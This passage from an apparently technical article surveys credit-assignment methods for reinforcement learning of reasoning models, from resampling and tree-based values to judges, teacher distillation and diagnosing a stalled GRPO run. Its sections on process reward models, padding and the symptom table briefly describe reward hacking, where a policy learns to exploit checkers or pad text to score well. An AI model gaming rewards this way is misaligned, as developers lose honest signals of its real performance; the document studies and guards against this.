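The value model had nevertheless passed the usual check, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9. It could have achieved much of that score just by recognising easy problems. Its errors also grew towards the end of a trace, whereas sampled estimates became more accurate because the outcome is usually almost settled by then. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the value model had memorised common openings and predicted poorly on the more varied text that followed.

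VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested. With the 7-billion-parameter model, each update took 583 seconds, compared with 312 for PPO, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy with 2.8 times fewer updates and in two-thirds of the time. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it did so in a third of the time. At equal accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO was also more accurate on the test problems, so more of what it learned carried over to new problems of the same kind.

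VinePPO differs from the PPO baseline in two ways. Its values are more accurate, and its credit is more local, because it credits each step with the change in value, while the baseline used a lambda of 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the gains to the better values, reasoning that the two runs were otherwise the same, but both differences may matter, as in the experiment by Manvi and colleagues.

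### The cost on long traces

These answers had at most 1,024 tokens. Resampling takes many more tokens for a reasoning model. Suppose a trace has 20 steps of equal length. Each continuation replaces half of the trace on average, so sampling nine from each step takes about 9 × 20 × ½ = 90 times the tokens in the trace, or 2.7 million for a trace of 30,000 tokens.

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) report in *RREDCoT* that measuring values for just 30 AIME problems, with at most 40 segments per trace, took 100 GPU-hours. Limiting the length of the continuations saves tokens, but they found that it cuts off many of them, including some that would have reached the right answer, which makes the estimates too low.

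The simplest way to reduce the sampling is to measure at fewer points. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) samples continuations once per segment and can apply the credit only to the tokens at the cutpoints instead of the whole segment. With five segments and nine continuations each, this reduces the sampled text to about 22 times the length of the trace.

### Using the rollouts that already exist

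A GRPO group already contains some of these continuations, namely whatever follows an opening that several rollouts share. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, call their way of using this Prefix-to-Tree. It merges the rollouts of a prompt into a tree that branches wherever they differ. The value of a point is the average reward of all rollouts that pass through it. Their training algorithm, TEMPO, adds the change in this value to the GRPO advantage:

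$$A_{i,t}=\frac{(R_i-\mu)+V(c_{t+1})-V(c_t)}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The added change is zero except where the tree branches.

In the earlier group of eight, five rollouts miscount and one of those five recovers. The value is 0.25 before the count, 0.2 after the miscount and 1 after the repair. In the trace that recovers, TEMPO still rewards the miscount, giving it +1.62 instead of GRPO's +1.73. The start of the repair gets +3.58, about twice what GRPO gives it.

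Once a rollout diverges from all the others, its value equals its own reward. The whole remaining change in value is therefore assigned to the first token that differs, even if that token only begins a different wording of the same idea. As with GRPO's implicit credit, long traces that diverge early benefit little.

The method worked well on short-answer tasks. Tran and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics and, separately, on medical exam questions. In mathematics, the smaller model scored 87.0% with TEMPO and 82.4% with GRPO, while the larger scored 91.0% and 87.6%. The gains on the medical questions were about three points. TEMPO also beat GRPO and PPO on four related benchmarks with both models, in roughly the same training time.

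Other methods create the branches deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes TreePO, which generates a prompt's rollouts as a tree. The model then processes each shared opening only once, and the algorithm compares the branches at every depth.

### Dividing credit among the steps of one trace

The change in value depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a trace counts the multiples correctly in two different ways, and either count alone would raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. The earlier count gets +0.4 and the later one gets 0. Shapley values, a concept from game theory, give each +0.2. They average a step's contribution over all the orders in which the steps could have been added:

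$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S_i\cup\{i\})-v(S_i)\big]$$

where $n$ is the number of steps, $S_i$ the set of steps that come before step $i$ in a given order, and $v$ the chance of success with a given set of steps. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^n$ sets, more than a million for 20 steps. *SCAR* (2025) reduces the number by using whole sentences as units in long answers and by approximating the values within groups of units.

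*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the steps of a trace into alternative chains and measures what each step contributes to them. Steps with zero credit show where a chain can be shortened. Across seven benchmarks, Li, Cao and colleagues report better results than GRPO, DAPO, VinePPO and *Segment Policy Optimization*, with accuracy gains of up to 11.6% and up to 18.1% fewer tokens.

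Li and colleagues prove that this division is fair and argue that it is compatible with PPO. But the policy gradient requires the effect of a step given everything already written, which is different from a fair share of the credit. In the example, the second count made no difference when the policy wrote it, and rewarding it would encourage repetition. Rearranged chains may also contain text that the policy would never write, such as a correction before the mistake.

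*RREDCoT* divides the reward without generating any extra text. After each segment, it computes the probabilities the model assigns to the known correct answer and to a reference solution. The changes in these two probabilities determine the segment's share of the reward. Training with it took 1.5 to 2 times the computing power of training without redistribution. With traces of up to 25,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RREDCoT scored 90.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 85.0% with GRPO, and 47.5% on AIME 2026, compared with 44.2%. On AIME 2025 it scored 58.3%, below the 60.0% with GRPO.

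The estimates depend on the reference solution. If a trace follows a different valid route, the reference may become less probable even as the model gets closer to the answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues accept that such estimates could be meaningless, but expect these cases to be rare in mathematics.

### Restarting where an error is suspected

Measuring every step uses most of the compute on steps that don't affect the outcome. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead choose one point in a failed trace and sample new continuations from it, which they call a reset. The policy also learns from these continuations, whereas VinePPO discards the ones it samples. For each prompt, training proceeds as follows.

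1. The policy writes its reasoning as a series of separate thoughts, up to 20 per trace. Training samples rollouts until one fails, sets that one aside, and collects four others as an ordinary group.
2. It picks a thought in the failed trace, keeps everything before it, and samples four continuations.
3. It computes GRPO advantages within each group of four. In the second group, the update applies only to the new text.

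The two versions differ in how they pick the thought. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks it at random. In Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), the policy receives its own failed trace, is told that the answer is wrong, and has to identify the first faulty thought.

If a failed trace contains the miscount, the right place to restart it is just after the list of multiples. Training then favors continuations that count correctly and succeed over those that miscount again. All the tokens in a continuation still share one advantage, so the reset only shortens the text over which the credit is spread.

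### What the guarantee says

A point is improvable if some next step there would beat the policy's average by at least $\tau$, and $p$ is the share of such points among those the policy reaches. Samanta and colleagues analyse conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm that resets to random points, and compare it with a version whose oracle always recognises improvable points.

| Points used | Samples sufficient for one update | Guaranteed gain |
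|---|---|---|
| Random | $N/(\tau^2p^2)$ | $\tau^2p^2/(8HR_{\max})$ |
| Improvable only | $N/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2p/(16HR_{\max})$ |

$N$ is the same quantity in both rows, $H$ is the number of steps, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step. If 10% of points are improvable, the oracle cuts the number of samples by a factor of 100 and increases the guaranteed gain by a factor of 5.

The saving in samples comes from a stronger signal. With random resets, nine out of ten measurements come from points with little to gain, so the average signal is about a tenth as large while the noise stays the same. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, so random resets need about 100 times as many. Samanta and colleagues also construct a case in which the usual estimate from random resets does need that many.

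The guarantee covers one update with a perfect oracle, and the sample count excludes checking candidate points, which takes less compute. SRPO uses a GRPO update and relies on the policy's own fallible judgement instead of a perfect oracle, so the theorem explains why good resets should help but doesn't guarantee that SRPO's resets will.

### Results on ten benchmarks and on code

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. SRPO scored highest on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo, while RRPO was comparable to GRPO overall. The scores below are percentages averaged over three training runs.

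| Model and benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad problems | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| OLMo, CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 74.8 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 | 33.9 | 54.5 |

Qwen did not improve on the kind of problem it had trained on, but its physics score rose by 19 points. Samanta and colleagues interpret the gains outside mathematics as generalization, but the models could also have scored higher by following the required answer format better. Some results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 11.8 points for SRPO on physics with Qwen and 25.7 for RRPO on CommonsenseQA with OLMo.

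The code experiment used OLMo and 383 medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times as fast as GRPO and RRPO, and its final pass rate was higher. Training and evaluation used the same problems with different unit tests, so the result measures how quickly the policy learned those problems. SRPO produced only 8% more tokens than GRPO, but training took 1.5 times as long because continuations can't be generated until a trace has failed and a thought has been chosen. If the speed-up refers to the number of updates, SRPO was about 1.3 to 2 times as fast in actual time.

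SRPO's resets succeeded more often when they began at or before the first error. Samanta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 locate the first error in the failed traces from the code run and compared those locations with the policy's reset points. About half of the resets began at or before the error Opus identified, and the rest kept the error in the text. At least one of four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the reset removed the error and in 16.3% when it did not. Part of this gap may arise because the policy finds its errors more easily on easier problems.

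Even good resets often fail, because they start from problems that the policy has just got wrong. The continuations succeeded 3.9% of the time at the first update and 12.5% by the eleventh. Depending on the update, 65% to 88% of the reset groups had identical outcomes and contributed nothing, compared with 31% to 66% of ordinary groups. This fits another finding, that keeping half of the eight rollouts as complete attempts worked better on most benchmarks than using all eight for resets.

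### What the measurement identifies

All these measurements depend on how the trace continues. Zhang defines the credit of an action $a$ as

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(a)-R(a')\,\big|\,z,\rho\big]$$

where $a'$ is an alternative drawn from a stated distribution, $z$ is the complete state before the action, and $\rho$ covers everything afterwards, including the continuation policy, the length limit and the checker. Changing any of these changes the quantity. With a tight length limit, for example, the miscount may be fatal because no room remains for the repair.

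Zhang proves that the average difference between the two branches is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$ if both start from the same restored state and share the same $\rho$. For a mathematics problem, feeding the text back to the model nearly restores the state, but it may not reproduce the model's exact internal state, and Zhang cites work showing that this can add noise to token credits. Repeating branches that should be identical shows how large the noise is.

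For agents, the text of a trace may not be enough to measure a step. Suppose a website has two versions, and the agent presses button 1 on one and button 0 on the other. The task always succeeds, but the log doesn't record the version. Button 1 could work on both versions and button 0 on only one, or the reverse. If both versions are equally common, button 1 is better by 0.5 in the first case and worse by 0.5 in the second. The log is the same in both cases, so no method can recover even the sign of the credit from it, however much data it has. The developer would have to restore the website itself and try both buttons.

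Zhang also audited how 42 papers on credit assignment deal with such problems. Two researchers coded the papers independently and agreed on 223 of 252 judgements. The methods in 19 papers explicitly addressed limits on replaying a situation, and those in 10 addressed hidden parts of the state. The 42 papers are not a random sample, so these figures do not describe the whole field.

To make claims comparable, Zhang proposes that each paper state its unit of credit, the alternative action, how it restored the state and what happened afterwards. Zhang ranks a rerun from a restored state as the strongest evidence. The outputs of value models and judge models count only as predictions until someone checks them against such reruns or real continuations.

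## Scoring the steps with a judge or a teacher model

Instead of resampling from each step, a developer can have a model read the trace and score the steps. The scores can measure whether a step is correct, whether it raises the chance of success, or whether a better-informed model would have written it. The results for the trace with the miscount and the repair are as follows.

| Step | Correct? | Change in value | Log-ratio for an informed model |
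|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the multiples | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Miscounts them | no | −0.4 | −1.61 |
| 3. Corrects the count | yes | +0.5 | +1.79 |
| 4. Finds the answer | yes | +0.4 | +0.51 |

The last column compares the policy with a hypothetical copy that knows in advance that the trace will succeed. It gives the logarithm of the ratio between the step's probability under the copy and its probability under the policy. If the copy revises its probabilities perfectly, Bayes' rule makes this ratio equal to the value after the step divided by the value before it. For the miscount, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and its logarithm is −1.61.

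The answers can also differ. A pointless remark can be correct without changing the chance of success. An error that cancels out an earlier one raises that chance.

### Process reward models

A process reward model reads the problem and the steps so far and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for mathematical word problems. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check every step of many solutions and trained a verifier to predict their judgements. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this verifier improved performance by about 8% over one trained on final answers.

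Human labels are expensive. Math-Shepherd, another 2023 method, replaced them with step values estimated by resampling, so its labels measure how likely a step is to lead to a correct final answer rather than whether the step itself is correct.

These models work well for choosing among finished answers. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained one on PRM800K, the public collection of Lightman's labels. They used it to rank 1,024 answers per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems. The top-ranked answer was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the most common answer and 42.4% for a single attempt.

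Judges that score steps have been less successful as rewards in training. DeepSeek listed them among its unsuccessful attempts while developing R1, and Cheng, Qiao and colleagues cite its warning about reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce text that scores well without being good. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, add that developers usually train the judge beforehand, so it has to score unfamiliar text once the policy changes.

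### Why adding up scores invites padding

Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. A judge might, for example, give 0.9 to every step that looks right, 0.1 to a wrong one and 0.7 to an answer without working.

| Trace | Sum of scores | Sum of log scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct steps | 3.6 | −0.42 | 0.9 |
| The miscount and the repair | 2.8 | −2.62 | 0.1 |
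| Ten true remarks and no answer | 9.0 | −1.05 | 0.9 |
| The bare answer | 0.7 | −0.36 | 0.7 |

If the step scores are added together, a trace of ten empty remarks gets the highest total. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the score as the reward. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so extra steps can only lower the total, and the bare answer gets the highest reward.

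Cheng, Qiao and colleagues show the same problem in a real training example with nine steps. The first three steps only set up the problem, and the other six try to solve it, with errors. With summed scores, the set-up steps got advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six solution steps got negative advantages. The policy learned to think about problems without solving them, and training collapsed early.

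Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that score, and later steps receive nothing. In practice, PURE uses a smoothed version of this rule, which gave all nine steps negative advantages, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step. Training on the judge's scores alone matched training on verifiable rewards in about 30% of the training steps. The best model also used verifiable rewards for a tenth of the data and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. However, when a trace recovers from an error, the repair comes after the worst step, so it receives no credit, and the whole trace counts as bad even though its answer is right.

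Rewarding the change in value also removes the incentive to pad, because extra remarks don't change the total reward. More generally, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if each step's reward is its advantage under any fixed policy, the total differs from the true objective only by a constant on average, so the best policy stays the same. Setlur and colleagues (2024) train judges to predict such progress rewards.

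Using the value after each step as its reward is unsafe, because a trace that stays at a 90% chance of success would receive 0.9 for every sentence. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which maximising such rewards loses at least a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels like Math-Shepherd's therefore need to be converted into differences between successive steps before training adds them up.

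### Judges that learn from final answers

PRIME, a method from 2025, obtains step rewards without step labels. It trains a judge, itself a language model $\pi_\phi$, to predict whether a trace is correct from the score

$$\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model and $\beta$ a constant. Since the score is a sum over tokens, each token's term can serve as its reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested a public 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME against their own GRPO model of the same size. It scored 78.3% on MATH, compared with 75.4% for GRPO, but only 15.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 30.0%. The two models came from different training runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

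A judge can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards such a judge only for predicting the outcome, and its written thoughts come to reflect which steps are correct. The paper's explanation is that if the steps largely determine the outcome, thoughts that predict the outcome well must contain information about the steps. The argument fails if the judge remains inaccurate, if it can predict the outcome without checking the steps, or if success depends only weakly on correct steps.

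### Scores from the policy's own probabilities

GRPO-VPS needs no separate judge. It divides a trace into segments with similar numbers of high-entropy tokens, appends the known correct answer $y^*$ after each segment, and records the probability that the policy gives it. The change in this probability becomes a bonus on top of the usual group advantage $A$, without division by the standard deviation:

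$$\tilde A_k=A+\alpha\big[\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_{\le k})-\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z_{<k})\big]$$

Here $z_{\le k}$ is the text up to the end of segment $k$, and $\alpha$ is 1.2. Suppose $A$ is +0.75, as in the earlier group of eight. Suppose also that the miscount lowers the probability of 1,683 from 0.3 to 0.1, and the repair then raises it to 0.6. The miscount gets +0.51 and the repair +1.35, so the update still rewards the miscount, but less than the repair.

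This is the probability that the policy would give the right answer if it had to stop now. A good plan may raise the chance of eventual success without yet raising this probability, so it would earn no bonus.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with at most 3,072 tokens per answer. Their method raised the average score on four benchmarks from 41.0% with GRPO to 43.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 51.2% to 52.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. But the smaller model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 18.3% to 15.0%. GRPO combined with a trained process reward model averaged 40.7% for the smaller model and 52.0% for the larger one, so the larger model did almost as well with a separate judge.

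The bonus can't replace the final reward. On MATH, training reached 50.1% with the bonus alone, 68.8% with the final reward alone and 72.0% with both.

The bonus also agreed to some extent with human step labels, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) between 0.75 and 0.80. This is weak evidence that the bonus finds mistakes, because if 60% of the steps were good, labeling every step good would also score 0.75.

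*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAR, which gives tokens with more influence on the final answer a larger share of the trace's advantage while keeping the total the same. OAR measures influence by replacing one token at a time with a blank and checking how far the probabilities of the final answer shift. A version that needs less compute adds small random noise to the model's input and estimates every token's influence in one backward pass.

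| Method | Average, Qwen2.5-7B | Average, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Training time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.3 | 57.3 | 1 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | not reported |
| Entropy bonus | 52.5 | 57.9 | not reported |
| OAR, cheaper version | 53.2 | 59.2 | 1.4 |
| OAR, blanking tokens | 53.7 | 59.5 | 4.2 |

The random weights show that uneven credit alone doesn't help. The averages combine single-attempt accuracy with success in at least one of 32 attempts, so they overstate accuracy in ordinary use. On AIME 2025, the general model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 9.4% to 12.2%. The result also depends on how many tokens get extra weight. With a stricter threshold, the version that uses less compute scored 74.2% on a set of 500 MATH problems, below GRPO's 75.8%.

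Influence has no sign, so OAR can't distinguish helpful tokens from harmful ones. In a successful trace, an influential mistake gets more reward than it would under GRPO. The answers also had at most 1,024 tokens, and blanking each token in turn would take far more compute for a trace of 30,000.

### Teachers that score every token

In on-policy distillation, the policy writes a trace and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training minimises

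$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid c_t)\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is the teacher, $c_t$ is the prompt with the text so far, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. A sampled token's score is $\log(q/\pi_\theta)$. If the policy writes "32" with a probability of 30% and the teacher would do so with 2%, the score is −2.7, whatever the final answer turns out to be.

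In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher, with extra information in the teacher's prompt. *A Brief Overview* (Cui, Li and Li, 2026) describes teachers that receive a worked solution, a compiler error or the results of failed tests. RECAP's signal for actions after a summary has the same form. Because self-distillation doesn't need a separate teacher, it typically uses 40% to 60% less GPU memory, according to Cui and colleagues.

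Unlike a baseline, a teacher's score differs between the possible next tokens, so it changes the training objective. In the earlier example, tokens A and B lead to a correct answer 95% and 85% of the time. Training on the outcome pushes the policy towards always choosing A. If the teacher chooses A only 30% of the time, distillation trains the policy to do the same, which gives a success rate of 88%. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that, in general, step rewards are safe if every action that maximises them also maximises the final outcome. The extra credit in GRPO-VPS and OAR also depends on the token and can shift the objective, although every update still uses the outcome.

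A teacher that has read the solution may also be a poor example for a policy that hasn't, because it has little reason to write "wait" or check a count. Cui and colleagues cite work in which self-distillation suppressed such expressions of uncertainty, which improved results on the trained tasks but worsened them elsewhere. One method for mathematics, AntiSD, reverses the signal and pushes the policy away from the copy of itself that has the extra information. Other methods use the final reward to set the direction of the update and the teacher to set only its size, so the teacher can't reward a wrong answer.

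A stronger teacher doesn't always help more. In *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with two different teachers. A teacher of the same size that had been trained with reinforcement learning produced large gains, while a 7-billion-parameter teacher with higher benchmark scores helped little. The smaller teacher's strongest corrections fell more often on the openings of sentences and on decisions about how to proceed, while the larger teacher's fell more often on digits and technical details.

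Hong and colleagues express the squared size of the average update as the product of three factors: how much the teacher's predictions differ from the policy's, how readily the policy's weights respond, and how closely the corrections at different positions align. A large difference therefore achieves little if the corrections cancel out. Distillation can also make a weak policy worse. The policy may copy the teacher's local habits and drift into traces that it cannot complete, where the teacher's corrections are also less reliable. Training the policy first on traces written by the teacher reduced this problem.

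### Losses when merging specialists

Developers also use on-policy distillation to combine several specialist models into one, as DeepSeek did for V4. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (November 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested what this preserves by training mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B with GRPO and distilling them back into the original model.

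Students trained with one teacher each reached 97% of their teachers' average score on the easier benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH500. On the harder AMC and AIME problems, they scored 8.6 points below the original model, while the specialists scored 11.4 points below it. Merging several specialists lowered scores on the harder problems by 11.2 points, compared with 15.7 points for reinforcement learning on the same mixture of tasks.

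The team's grouping of benchmarks exaggerates these losses somewhat, because it classed a benchmark as outside the training range if any specialist's score fell to 97% of the original or lower. But a student of the stronger Qwen3-32B, which played no part in the grouping, also lost 3.0 points on the harder problems.

Merged skills did not combine well either. Distillation from a code teacher and a long-document teacher improved the model at both skills, but its score on code tasks with long inputs stayed at 44%, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. Reinforcement learning on the mixture reached 46%. On SWE-bench Verified, which combines coding with tool use, distillation raised the score from 6.6% to 8.1%, compared with 7.8% for mixed reinforcement learning and 9.8% for the teacher.

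Broader training data removed the loss on hard mathematics. When Qwen3-32B was the teacher and 10% of the problems came from a wider collection, the student beat the original model on all five benchmarks. Much of the loss thus seems to come from the narrow data, and commercial developers use much broader mixtures. Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not tune the mixtures or repeat training with different random seeds. Distillation also has no independent signal of correctness, and reinforcement learning eventually overtook it in a small artificial task where the policy could learn well from a checker.

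### Whether step labels are needed in principle

If final rewards contain almost as much usable information as step rewards, better algorithms could make step labels unnecessary. Jia and colleagues prove a result of this kind for learning from a fixed collection of traces. Their method looks for step rewards $\hat r$ that add up to the known total $R$ of each trace:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\sum_{\text{traces}}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

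Here $s_h$ is the situation at step $h$, $a_h$ the action taken and $H$ the number of steps. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use $\hat r$. With $N$ traces, the error in a policy's estimated total reward is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $C$ measures coverage. Coverage is the largest factor by which the new policy visits any combination of situation and action more often than the policy that collected the data.

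The proof shows why errors in the step rewards can't go unnoticed by cancelling within each trace if many traces pass through the same situation and what happens afterwards doesn't depend on how they got there. The same beginnings then occur with many different endings. If the errors in the beginnings varied widely, the errors in the endings could not cancel them every time, and some traces would have the wrong total reward.

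The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the data cover what the new policy does. The number of traces, $N$, grows with the cube of the number of steps, $H^3$, so ten times as many steps may require a thousand times as many traces for the same guarantee.

Coverage is the main difficulty for language models. The situation is the whole text so far, so two traces that differ in one word never share a situation after that word. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that at the token level, their condition essentially becomes coverage of whole traces. If a new policy makes each token in a 1,000-token trace 1% more likely in relative terms, the whole trace becomes about 21,000 times as likely. At 30,000 tokens, the factor exceeds $10^{129}$, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

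Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extend the positive result to policies that collect their own data, again under coverage conditions. They also construct a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes exponentially more samples than learning from step rewards as the number of features in the reward grows. So outcome and step rewards are not equivalent in general, even for short tasks.

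The theorem also compares final rewards with step rewards that add up to them. Human correctness labels provide different information, because an annotator can mark a step as faulty even when the trace ends with the right answer. The theorem therefore does not establish whether such labels are worth their cost. It also does not establish whether GRPO or PPO comes close to the efficiency it allows.

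## Recognising a run in which credit goes to the wrong places

When accuracy levels off during training, the policy may have reached its limit, or the updates may have stopped reinforcing what helps. For example, the GRPO run that led the MiniCPM RL Team to develop JustRL II stalled at 74%, but the same starting model later reached 81% with a different recipe.

### A run that stalled

The team trained MiniCPM5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that already wrote long chains of thought, on about 100,000 mathematics problems from three open collections. They sampled eight rollouts of up to 128,000 tokens for each prompt. The GRPO recipe came from *JustRL*, which had used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps, so the recipe does not always stall early.

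Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from about 61% to 74% in the first 150 steps and did not improve over the next 250. Between steps 100 and 200, the average answer grew from about 30,000 tokens to 50,000. The share of answers cut off at the limit rose from 1% to between 6% and 8%, and repetition rose to 2–3%. Most of the extra 20,000 tokens per answer evidently did not help. GRPO can reinforce such text because it gives every token in a successful trace the same advantage, including those in needless checks and loops.

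The training software discarded the 55% to 70% of groups in which all eight answers received the same grade. It therefore had to generate 2.2 to 3.3 groups for each one it could use. With eight answers of 50,000 tokens in each group, that is roughly 0.9 to 1.3 million tokens per usable group. If every prompt had the same success rate, that rate would have to be about 93–96% or 4–7% to produce so many groups with identical grades. Many of the problems were therefore far too easy or far too hard for this model.

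The team blamed the data as well as the coarse credit. Some problems had wrong stored answers or answers that a program could not check. Suppose a problem's stored answer is wrong, seven of eight rollouts solve the problem correctly, and the eighth makes a mistake that matches the stored answer. The mistaken rollout gets an advantage of +0.875 and each correct one gets −0.125. The filter that removes groups with identical grades keeps this group but discards well-labelled problems that the policy always solves. Bad labels could therefore take up a growing share of the updates as the policy improves.

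Wrong reference answers also occur in collections written by experts. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers wrong or physically defective.

### What the team changed

OpenBMB's *JustRL II base model*, the model card for the starting checkpoint, describes three stages of data repair. The team checked whether each problem was solvable, compared its stored answer with independent solutions from strong models, and removed every problem the starting model solved in all eight attempts. This left 32,412 problems, about a third of the original set.

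The team also added a value model to GRPO's groups. The model's average prediction starts at the success rate on the training problems, and its lambda adapts to the length of the answer. Another change limits overlong answers. Because the team kept the groups, it can also check the value model against the success rate measured from the eight grades for each prompt.

With the full recipe, accuracy on AIME 2025 reached 81% by step 334. This was seven points above the baseline, or about two of the benchmark's 30 problems.

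This comparison does not isolate the value model. The team's diagnosis describes a baseline trained on the original 100,000 problems, but according to its summary figure and OpenBMB, the baseline used the same data as JustRL II. If the baseline used the original problems, the gain reflects better data as well as better credit assignment. Even if it used the repaired ones, the gain combines the effects of the value model and the length control, which acts directly on one of the symptoms. Batch size may matter too, since Wei and colleagues found that GRPO catches up with value-model methods when batches are large.

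### Symptoms and tests

The stalled run shows that training can go wrong even if the policy never exploits the checker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), however, describes such exploitation, for example through weak test cases for code, as the only way that verifiable rewards can fail. The table lists common symptoms and what to do about them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
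|---|---|---|---|
| Length grows while accuracy stands still | Useless text shares the reward; division by length favours long wrong answers | Plot length against accuracy, separately for correct and wrong answers | Weight tokens equally; limit overlong answers; add a value model |
| Repetition | Loops in successful traces get full credit | Count repeated passages in correct and wrong answers | Lower the reward of overlong answers; give credit by token |
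| Falling entropy | Updates keep reinforcing choices the policy already prefers | Track entropy per token and the variety of answers to one prompt | Raise the upper clipping limit; add harder prompts |
| Low explained variance in the value model | The value model has had too little training or lags behind the policy | Compare predictions with final rewards, also within groups | Pretrain the value model; update it more often; use the group mean meanwhile |
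| Sampling and training copies drift apart | Older weights or different software produced the rollouts | Compare the two copies' probabilities for the same tokens | Drop tokens with large differences; use fresher rollouts |
| Correct answers from wrong reasoning | The reward depends only on the answer | Audit a sample of correct traces | Lower the reward of flawed traces |
| Exploitation of the checker | Tests are too weak or answer matching is too loose | Run hidden tests; inspect sudden jumps in reward | Repair the checker; remove affected problems |
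| Non-standard language | The reward does not depend on wording | Ask other models to predict the answer from the trace | Reward consistent language; train on readable traces first |

A single symptom is seldom enough for a diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers also grew longer, but its accuracy rose at the same time.

Drift between the two copies is easy to miss because ordinary clipping does not catch all of it. If a token has an advantage of −1 but has become ten times as likely since the sampling copy wrote it, clipping leaves it in the update because its probability moved in the opposite direction to the one the advantage favours. The token then counts ten times as much as one with the same advantage whose probability has not changed. In asynchronous training, the sampling copy may change several times while writing a single trace.

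Hou and colleagues' safeguard in SAO therefore applies regardless of the sign of the advantage. In their mathematics runs, it drops every token whose current probability is less than 0.7 times or more than 6 times the recorded one. A low clipping rate does not prove that the copies agree, since VAPO without this rule collapsed after about 90 steps even though its clipping rate stayed near zero.

### Reading explained variance

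Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show why zero is the natural boundary for explained variance. Let $S$ be the variance of the true values, $E$ the variance of the value model's errors, and $N$ the randomness that remains in the outcome even when the true value is known. If the errors are independent of the rest, then

$$\text{explained variance}=1-\frac{E+N}{S+N}=\frac{S-E}{S+N}$$

The result is positive only if the errors vary less than the true values do.

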